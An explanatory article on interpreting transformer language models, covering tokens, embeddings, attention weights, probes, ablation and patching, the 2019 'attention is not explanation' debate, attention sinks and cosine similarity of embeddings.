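# Choosing which internal evidence to trust when interpreting a neural network

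## What can be read from a neural network, and why is there a choice to make?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. An automatic training procedure adjusts these numbers from random starting values, so nobody has a record of what any of them is for. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. When one writes something surprising, its developers usually cannot say why without examining its internal computations.

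Anyone who has a neural network's parameters can run it on a prompt and save every intermediate value. Interpreting those values is harder, because different kinds of values can support different explanations, and researchers have no agreed rule for choosing which to trust.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a short prompt can show how they work. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the prompt "The official language of France is", which should continue with "French", through GPT-2 Medium, a mid-sized model in a family OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, but later models keep its general design.

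The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words stay whole, so this prompt becomes six tokens. Rarer words are split into pieces. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Data visualization empowers", which becomes "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". At this stage, a researcher can record only a list of whole numbers, each giving a token's position in a fixed vocabulary.

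Each of those numbers identifies one row of a large table, and that row is the token's embedding. *Deep Dive Into GPT-2* prints out the structure of the smallest GPT-2, whose table has 50,257 rows, one per token in the vocabulary, with 768 numbers in each row. These values are fixed after training, so "France" gets the same 768 numbers in a sentence about wine as in one about war. GPT-2 then adds another vector that marks the token's position in the text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most newer models bring in word order later, inside the attention step.

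From here on, each token position carries a running sum, the residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and every layer adds to the sum twice, once from an attention step and once from a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out a rescaling step:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The sum after a given layer is called the hidden state, and it again has 768 numbers for each position. At the last position, the sum starts as the embedding of "is", which contains no information about France. Only attention can move information between positions, so it must bring any information about France that the model needs from another position.

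Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head turns the hidden state at every position into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

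Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The shares are the attention weights, and each head has six of them at "is". The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream at "is". Researchers dispute whether an attention weight shows what a model relied on. In GPT-2 Medium, Yao and colleagues found a head, L14H7, that carries "France" to the last position.

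An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, passes each result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the outputs by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. The function's outputs are the neuron activations. Each is a number that measures how strongly the hidden state matches a pattern the neuron learned in training. For the France prompt, an MLP some layers after L14H7 maps "France" to "French".

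After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at "is" by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, a sampling rule picks a token, and the model appends it to the text and starts again. The output consists of the scores and the chosen text.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the score for "French" splits into a sum of contributions from each head, each MLP and the embedding, because every component only adds to the stream. The sum is arithmetically sound but incomplete as an explanation, because it counts only what each part adds directly. If L14H7 matters because it supplies input to a later MLP, most of its importance will be attributed to that MLP.

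### Four sources, and tools for reading them

A researcher interpreting a language model has four main sources of evidence: embeddings, attention weights, hidden states and outputs. They differ in how much of the prompt they reflect. An embedding reflects one token without its context, and an attention weight concerns a pair of positions in one head. A hidden state can draw on everything up to its position, and the output depends on the whole computation. Access also differs, because users of commercial models normally see only the output text.

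A list of 768 numbers means nothing to the human eye, so researchers have built tools to read it or to test it.

A probe is a small classifier, often a single matrix multiplication, that researchers train to predict some property from a frozen model's hidden states. If a probe can correctly predict from the hidden state at "is" whether the country in the prompt is in Europe, that hidden state contains the information in a form a simple classifier can extract.

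Ablation removes an internal value, by setting it to zero or to its average, and compares the output with and without it. Yao and colleagues used this to find what they call a knowledge circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that handles one fact. They cut the connections in turn and kept a connection $e$ only if the log-probability of the right answer fell by at least a set threshold:

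$$S(e) = \log p_{\text{whole model}}(\text{French}) - \log p_{\text{without } e}(\text{French})$$

Activation patching replaces a value inside the network with one recorded on another input. A researcher could run "The official language of Japan is", save a hidden state, insert it into a run of the same prompt about France, and check whether the answer changes from "French" to "Japanese". Steering adds a chosen vector, scaled up or down, to the hidden states to shift the model's behaviour, for example towards politeness.

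Other methods translate hidden states into something closer to words. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns without labels. Researchers name an entry after looking at the texts that activate it, and the named entry is called a learned feature. Verbalisation methods produce whole sentences. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes several that pass the hidden state to an auxiliary language model. LatentQA and Activation Oracles train that model on questions and answers about the original text, while Natural Language Autoencoders train it to reconstruct the hidden state.

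### Plenty of numbers, several explanations

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares an interpretability researcher to a neuroscientist with a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, which no real neuroscientist has. Yet the numbers researchers can read from a model do not by themselves explain how it works, and they are of little use for predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

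The France prompt shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher looks only at attention weights and sees that a head at "is" gives most of its weight to "France". At least two mechanisms would produce those weights. The model might move the country's name to the end of the sentence and compute the language there, which is roughly what Yao and colleagues report. Or it might compute the answer early on, at the word "France", and use the head to move that answer to the end. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports something close to this second mechanism for the prompt "The capital of France is". Heads at the last position, also including one numbered 14.7, extract the capital from the country's position, and what they extract depends mostly on MLPs in the early layers. Both accounts may be right, since a language and a capital are different facts.

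Other sources suggest different explanations. Yao and colleagues conclude from hidden states that the answer is typically in the residual stream by the middle or later layers, and that the remaining layers mainly raise its score. Someone comparing embeddings might find "France" and "French" close together and suspect plain word association. A modern chat model asked for its reason might cite the French constitution. That reason is true, but it doesn't show where in the network the word came from.

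Even strong evidence about where a concept is located in a model can mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers may have such evidence and still manage to alter the model's knowledge of the concept by changing a different part of the model.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Some of these disagreements go away once we know which question each kind of evidence can answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort these questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causal questions. The first rung, association, is about whether two things go together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing one changes the other. The third, counterfactuals, is about how a particular case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above.

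Their worked example is refusal, the behaviour of a model that declines a harmful request.

To test for an association, a researcher collects many prompts, records whether the model refused each one, and trains a probe to predict refusal $y$ from the hidden states $h$ at some layer. If the probe predicts well, $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, and the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer. This doesn't show that the model represents refusal there, let alone that the layer computes it. The probe would score just as well if an earlier layer encoded something else, such as the prompt mentioning a weapon, and this separately affected both the hidden states and the refusal.

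To intervene, the researcher overwrites the hidden state with a chosen value $\tilde h$, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the refusal rate with the usual one. Pearl's notation for this is $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$. If refusals go up, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. This is a causal finding, which a probe cannot provide. It does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, because another route through the network might also produce refusals. It also does not show that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

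When a jailbreak has succeeded on a particular prompt, the counterfactual question is what change to the hidden state would have made the model refuse. An answer supports a claim about that run only. To extend the claim to other prompts, the researcher also needs a model of how the parts of the network depend on one another.

Researchers can rerun a prompt with the same parameters and random seed, changing one hidden state along the way. For a single run and an exact replacement, this seems enough to support a counterfactual claim, and Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. Their concern applies more strongly to the claims researchers usually want to make, such as what would have happened had the model not represented the request as harmful. To test such a claim, researchers must say which numbers represent the request's harmfulness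 and what should stay fixed while those numbers change. Overwriting a hidden state may also alter how later layers process it, so that part of the measured effect comes from the patch itself.

Most interpretability methods are on the two lower rungs. Probes, attention weights and the names given to learned features are associational, while ablation, patching and steering are interventions. Zhang and colleagues rank methods in much the same order on practical grounds. They rate the causal strength of probing as weak and that of ablation and patching as strong, though ablation and patching require more computation.

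Interpretability papers often word their claims more strongly than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compare the wording of claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% used wording that suits a higher rung than the method reached, such as "the model encodes X" when the evidence was a probe. Treating some of these phrases as convention lowered the figure to 47%. Seven language models repeated the scoring and agreed only moderately, so the result is no more precise than "about half". The scoring covers only wording, and a claim that overstates its evidence can still be true.

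### Why the evidence rarely singles out one explanation

Moving up the ladder does not remove every ambiguity, because a quantity may still not be identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence leaves only one possible value for it. In interpretability, several explanations more often fit the evidence equally well, and Joshi and colleagues call such a group an equivalence class. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which we can tell apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, what we can learn about a model depends on which experiments we can run.

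Autoencoders give a clean mathematical case. Suppose an encoder $r$ turns a hidden state $x$ into a list of features and a decoder $q$ turns the list back, with some reconstruction error. Now scramble the features with any invertible transformation $a^{-1}$ and let the decoder undo it:

$$\|x - q(r(x))\|^2 = \|x - (q \circ a)(a^{-1} \circ r(x))\|^2$$

If one version has one feature for speech and another for music, a different version with identical error has two features that each blend speech and music. Sparse autoencoders reduce the number of possible solutions by adding a penalty that favours using few features at a time, but several different sparse solutions can still score about equally well.

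*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how large such a group can get, using a network small enough to count the group's members. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The natural question is which one the trained network uses, and where in the network it does so.

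They first listed every sub-network that could carry a signal from the inputs to the output and ran each on its own. Eighty-five computed XOR without error. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates consistent with the recorded activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per sub-network. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where swapping internal values had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this strict interventional test, with 159 perfect placements between them.

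As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of sub-network readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation did not settle the choice. The one encouraging result was that training a network on several logic functions at once lowered the count, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks together, so they may have fewer rival explanations than a network that only computes XOR, but nobody can list the candidates in a model of that size to check. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and they think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why.

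Whether the choice of explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to suppress one behaviour on a known set of prompts can use any explanation that works, and Méloux and colleagues consider that reasonable. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test supports wider use only if explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere have been ruled out. In the XOR network, the 85 perfect sub-networks agree on every combination of inputs, so choosing the wrong one makes no difference until somebody alters a neuron. But a language model can always be given a new prompt, and two explanations that fit every tested prompt can disagree about it.

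## Do attention weights show what a model relied on?

Of the four sources, attention weights look most like a ready-made explanation. Each token gets one weight, the weights add up to 1, and shading each word by its weight produces a heatmap that looks like highlighted text. For years, researchers published these heatmaps to show why a model had given its answer, but few checked whether the highlighted words had affected it.

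### What a heatmap leaves out

An attention head uses its weights to average the value vectors. Leaving out the final matrix multiplication, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the value vector at $j$. A heatmap shows the weights and omits the vectors they multiply.

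Two small examples show why this matters. To keep the arithmetic short, each value vector has only one number. Suppose a head reads three tokens with values 2, 2 and −1. Here is its output for two different sets of weights:

$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 1.4$$

$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 1.4$$

One heatmap would highlight the first token and the other the second, yet the head outputs 1.4 in both cases. The difference never reaches later layers, so it cannot affect what they compute.

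Now suppose there are only two tokens, with values 0 and 3, and the head gives 90% of its attention to the token with value 0:

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$$

The whole output comes from the token that got 10% of the attention.

The heatmap highlights the wrong token when the values are 0 and 3. With values 2, 2 and −1, each heatmap accurately describes its own calculation, but the weights could have been quite different without changing the result. People still disagree about whether that counts against attention as an explanation.

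Real value vectors are longer, which rules out most such coincidences in a short text but not in a long one. In the smallest GPT-2, each head's value vectors have 64 numbers. A change in the weights that leaves the output unchanged has to satisfy 64 equations, one for each number, plus another that keeps the total at 1. Once a head attends to more than 65 tokens, there are more weights than equations, so some other set of weights always gives exactly the same output, though it may differ only slightly from the original.

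*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\|a_{ij} v_j\|$, instead of the weight alone. In the two-token example, the lengths are 0 and 0.3, so the correct token ranks first. This measure does not help with the three-token example, where two different rankings still lead to the same output.

### The dispute of 2019

The best-known argument about attention concerned models that are very small by today's standards. Most were text classifiers built on an LSTM (long short-term memory network) or a similar older design, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a hidden state after each word. An attention layer then took a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer used the resulting vector to make a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. Attention was arguably more likely to explain a prediction in these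 models than in a transformer, because they often had only one set of attention weights per text, applied just before the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and substituting different weights should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. They used Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, attention's correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.3 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it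 was around 0.1 with either. They did not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth, but those two measures mostly agreed with each other more than with attention.

In "Attention is not Explanation," Jain and Wallace tested whether the weights mattered by changing only the attention and holding the hidden states fixed. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for the text classifiers).

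In one negative film review, the model's own weights highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and produced essentially the same prediction, and shuffling the weights typically moved the prediction by only 0.006. Many texts in every dataset gave similar results. The clearest exception was a set of hospital notes about patients with diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those notes reveal the diagnosis.

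Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention by setting chosen weights to zero, rescaling the others to total 1, and checking whether the classifier's decision changed. One of their models sorted questions from the Yahoo Answers website by topic, using attention over sentences. In 8.7% of cases, zeroing the weight of the most-attended sentence changed the decision and zeroing that of a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3%. The most-attended sentence therefore affected the decision more often than a random one, but in 89.6% of cases neither did, perhaps because any of several sentences was enough to identify the topic.

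Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed. If attention ranked items by importance, no other order should change the decision with fewer removals, but ranking by gradient often did. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients, or better.

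That contrast suggests the problem arises because an LSTM's hidden state at "waste" also holds information from the surrounding words, so the attention weight on that position doesn't apply to that word alone. Consistent with this, when Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Transformers have the same problem, since every hidden state after the first layer can contain information from other positions.

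Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced those weights. An IMDB review averages 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it would be surprising if the search found no alternative. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people offer attention as one possible explanation, so the existence of another does not make it false.

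"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested a simple control that forced the classifier to give every word equal weight. On news articles, its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the hockey and baseball posts, it fell from 0.942 to 0.934. These classifiers hardly needed attention, so the fact that shuffling their attention weights had little effect is no evidence about models that do need it. On the diabetes notes, where attention was useful, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

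They also retrained the classifier from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights stayed similar on short film-review sentences but varied considerably on notes about patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those notes less impressive.

Next, they trained complete adversarial models to reproduce the original predictions while moving their attention as far away as possible. This is a fairer test, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. The training succeeded on all four remaining datasets, with F1 scores similar to the original models'. The new attention weights clearly differed from the original ones, though less than those Jain and Wallace had found.

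Finally, they asked whether the weights would be useful to a simpler network that sees each word on its own. They fixed that network's attention in advance, using equal weights, the original classifier's weights or an adversarial model's weights. These are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Equal weights | Original classifier's weights | Adversarial model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
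| Anaemia notes | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights every time, though only barely on the film-review sentences. The adversarial weights did much worse than the originals on everything except the anaemia notes. So ordinary training puts information about useful words into the attention weights, and a model trained to attend elsewhere mostly loses it. But this only concerns which words are useful for the task. A classifier can give weight to a useful word and still reach its decision some other way.

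The results of these papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and they can all be true. Jain and Wallace showed that different attention weights can often produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith showed that ranking inputs by attention weight is a noisy way to identify which ones a decision depends on. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights are not arbitrary, but they also advise caution when using attention to find the one faithful explanation of a decision. Attention is easiest to defend as a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader but doesn't necessarily match the model's computation, so it isn't enough to show what the model relied on.

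### Tests on transformers

Results from small classifiers need not carry over to language models. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, intervened directly on four of them: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 3.2. They suspected that function tokens, such as "of", "the" and commas, help to relay context along a sentence. If so, more attention to them might help the model. They added a bonus to the score of every function token before the softmax:

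$$a'_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_j\right)$$

Here $B_j$ is a constant $\delta$ if token $j$ is a function token, and 0 otherwise. The bonus is the same in all heads and layers.

With $\delta = 2$, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in the smaller LLaMA, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. In absolute terms, both increases were less than 0.003. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger LLaMA got worse, though Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds and call that result preliminary.

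They conclude that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not how much attention they receive. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a token becomes more useful as its share of attention grows, but it supports the broader conclusion less well. They confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", a word they define for attention but also use for predictions, so the sizes are hard to interpret. Adding a bonus in every head also gives little evidence about whether the model needed its original attention.

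In a second experiment, Dangal and Shakya hid a fact in a passage and tested whether the model could retrieve it 80 tokens later. OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials, and the smaller LLaMA did so in 58.5%. They also found that attention fades faster with distance in the LLaMA. Together, these results seem to link faster fading to worse retrieval, although Dangal and Shakya read the experiment as evidence that fading attention does not predict retrieval.

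*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares a model's attention when it followed an instruction not to use a certain word with its attention when it used the word anyway. In the cases where the word was hardest to avoid, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These averages therefore didn't predict whether the model would use the word, but they were taken over all heads and could easily hide a single head that determined the outcome.

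A much smaller transformer allows a closer comparison. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained two-layer transformers to distinguish elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Curves of rank 0 have finitely many solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are both rational numbers, and curves of rank 1 have infinitely many. The model receives a sequence of 128 numbers computed from each curve and classifies about 99% of curves correctly.

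Konda measured each position's influence by activation patching. For pairs of curves, one of rank 0 and one of rank 1, he copied the hidden state at a single position from the rank-0 run into the rank-1 run. A position's score is the share of the gap between the two outputs that this copying closes. Position 31 scored highest, at 0.034, but received less than 1% of the attention in the first-layer head that he compared with the patching results. Position 11 received the most attention in that head, 10.1%, but was not among the ten most influential positions. Position 13 ranked high on both measures.

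The mismatch is clear, but position 31's share of under 1% may have been fairly ordinary. The model reads 129 positions, including an extra one that it uses for its verdict, so an even split would give each about 0.8%.

The attention weights were also broadly accurate. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others, so a good solution should concentrate on primes. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads gave prime positions more attention than composite ones, and seven of the ten most influential positions were primes. A researcher looking only at attention would have learned that primes matter but misidentified the most important one.

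### Attention sinks

In many language models, the first token receives the most attention, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines sinks as tokens that absorb a disproportionate amount of attention while contributing little meaning. They show the same pattern as the two-token example above, on a large scale.

Sinks make sense once we remember that a head's weights must add up to 1. A head that has nothing useful to move at some position cannot give zero attention to everything, so it needs somewhere harmless to put the excess. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works out what happens if the first token, numbered 0, has a value vector close to zero:

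$$o_i \approx (1 - a_{i0}) \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i0}} v_j$$

The sum is what the head would output if all its attention were divided among the tokens other than the sink. The factor in front scales that output, so if the sink takes 95% of the attention, the output shrinks to a twentieth of that size. The weight on a sink therefore indicates how active the head is at this position, but it isn't evidence that the first word was important.

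How badly sinks distort a heatmap depends on how much each token really adds. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure this by taking direction into account as well as length:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

The cosine is positive if the value vector points the same way as the output and negative if it points the opposite way. The contributions add up to 1. In the three-token example with weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the contributions are 1, 0.14 and −0.14, so the third token offsets part of what the other two contribute.

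In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights accounted for only 5.5% of the variance in these contributions, or 45% when the first token was excluded. Some agreement is inevitable because the attention weight is one of the three factors in the formula. Multiplying it by the cosine raised the figure to 83%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also blanked out value vectors, except those of sinks, in four language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ranking tokens by contribution was better than ranking them by attention at identifying both necessary and unnecessary tokens. But a contribution describes only what a token adds to one attention layer, and later layers may not use it.

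Attention sinks do slightly more than absorb unneeded attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector tends to point away from the others, so it partly cancels the combined contribution of many tokens with small, unimportant weights. When they shrank that vector towards zero, the model became steadily worse at predicting text. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some sinks have long value vectors and can dominate a head's output. We cannot tell from the heatmap which kind of sink we are looking at.

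Models that process images have sinks too. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten vision-language models, which split a picture into tokens and process them together with a written question. In four of the models, a few image tokens outside the object in question received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where the effect was strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. Their keys point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text's sink, so they attract attention in the same way.

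The team edited the keys to remove that resemblance. Most of the freed attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three points, but the heatmaps changed a great deal. Before the edit, the most-attended image token never lay on the object the question was about, but afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. When the researchers let one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, zoom in on the most-attended region, the crop missed the object 78% of the time with the raw heatmap and 10% with the cleaned one.

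The same cleaning does not work for every model. In Google's Gemma-4 models, most layers can attend only to nearby tokens, and the question's tokens are often too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but they have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing these tokens changes the answers. Sinks in Gemma-4 therefore can't be disregarded as they can in the other models.

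### Where information could have moved

Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so attention weights show which positions each head could draw on, which hidden states and outputs do not. If a head gives a position almost no weight, little information can have come from that position through that head, unless the value vector there is unusually long. A high weight is weaker evidence that the model relied on a position, because the head may have moved nothing useful from it.

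This makes a heatmap a reasonable source of ideas. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recommend using it that way and then removing or rescaling heads to test those ideas. They cite a 2025 study by Basile and colleagues, who suppressed 32 heads associated with toxic language and reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%, far more than suppressing random heads did. That result supports studying heads but not reading heatmaps, because Basile and colleagues chose the heads based on the heads' output to the residual stream. Kadem and Zheng also report that some heads with readable attention patterns were dispensable, while some with baffling patterns were critical. It is also easy to find, among hundreds of heads, one whose heatmap happens to fit the output.

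Removing a whole head removes both its weights and its values, so the result doesn't confirm that any particular heatmap shows what the model relied on. Changing a single connection is a more precise test. Suppose that on the France prompt, head L14H7 gives "France" a high weight from the last position. If the model relies on that connection, setting this one weight to zero should lower the score for "French", and replacing only the value vector at "France" with the one from the Japan prompt should push the answer towards "Japanese". If neither happens, either the heatmap is misleading about this head or another head is bringing in the same information.

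## What do embeddings reveal about what a model knows?

Embeddings are the easiest of the four sources to obtain. The table of vectors is part of the model's parameters, so anyone who has downloaded the model can look up the row for "France" without running it. The table is also fixed, so any relations between its rows apply to every text the model reads, an advantage that Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*.

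A word's row is the same in every context, which limits what we can learn from it. For example, "bank" has one row for both the river and the money. Researchers also use "embedding" for vectors that do depend on context. A sentence embedding, which search software uses to compare texts, usually comes from hidden states. Here, "embedding" means only the fixed row in the input table. The distinction matters because some well-known warnings about embeddings come from experiments on hidden states.

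Researchers usually read embeddings in one of two ways. They measure how similar two vectors are, or they train a second model to predict, from a word's vector, the properties people list for that word, such as "has feathers".

### Comparing vectors

The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and their lengths make no difference.

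Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, found the nearest neighbours of "run" in the embeddings of six language models with between 135 million and 671 billion parameters. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, the five nearest were all versions of "run" with a capital letter, a leading space or a full stop in front, and none was "running", "runner" or "ran". On the two word families that suited his measure best, about two thirds of the nearest five were variants of this kind. The model receives "run" and "Run" as two unrelated numbers, so it had to learn from usage that they are the same word. But these neighbours give little evidence about whether the model knows what running is.

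The same cosine can also mean different things in different models. Shravan found that two tokens picked at random have an average cosine of 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M and 0.02 in Qwen3-32B. A cosine of 0.45 between "France" and "French" would therefore be average in the first model but far above average in the second.

In some models, cosine similarity is arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems, which predict whether a user will like a film from the dot product of a user vector and a film vector. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that their cosine is 0. Now multiply the first number in every film vector by 10 and divide the first number in every user vector by 10. Every dot product stays the same, and so does every recommendation. But the films' vectors are now (10, 1) and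 (10, −1), and their cosine is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{101} \times \sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

Rescaling has changed the films' embeddings from unrelated to nearly identical, but the system behaves exactly as before. Steck and colleagues proved that one common training objective allows any such rescaling, while another determines the scale. Their proof covers only linear models. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not demonstrate them.

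*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If training forces every film vector to have length 1, the rescaling is ruled out, at least when there are many vectors pointing in varied directions. Bouhsine concedes that normalising the vectors after training does not fix the problem. This matters for language models, because most of them don't hold the rows of the input table to a fixed length. The defence works better for sentence embeddings, which developers often train with cosine similarity in mind. Even there, it shows only that the cosine is well defined, not that it tracks meaning.

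Another problem, mostly in hidden states, is that a few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. They removed the dimension that contributed most to the cosine, then measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the other 767 dimensions could explain. Those dimensions explained between 81% and 99.9% of the variation for the fixed embeddings, depending on the model. For the hidden states in BERT's layer 11, they explained only 4.6%, so similarity there depended almost entirely on one dimension. The dimensions that dominated the cosine did not have a matching influence on the models' predictions.

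The largest dimension's share of the variance can indicate whether cosine similarity is a good way to compare embeddings. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 similarity measures on sentence embeddings from 19 models. In the ten models whose variance was spread fairly evenly across dimensions, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the correct labels by only 0.001. In the other nine, a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative improved the correlation by 0.055. Measures that compare the order of the numbers in each vector did well because a few huge values can't dominate them. The largest dimension's share is also easy to compute for an input embedding table, but Parupudi's results don't show that the same threshold applies there.

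Word frequency also has a small effect on cosine similarity. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports that cosine underestimates the similarity of common words relative to human ratings, with a correlation of −0.18 between frequency and the error.

### Predicting properties

Predicting properties seems to avoid these difficulties, because the second model can learn which dimensions matter. But even if it can predict from the vector for "raven" that ravens are black and can fly, the embedding may not contain those facts.

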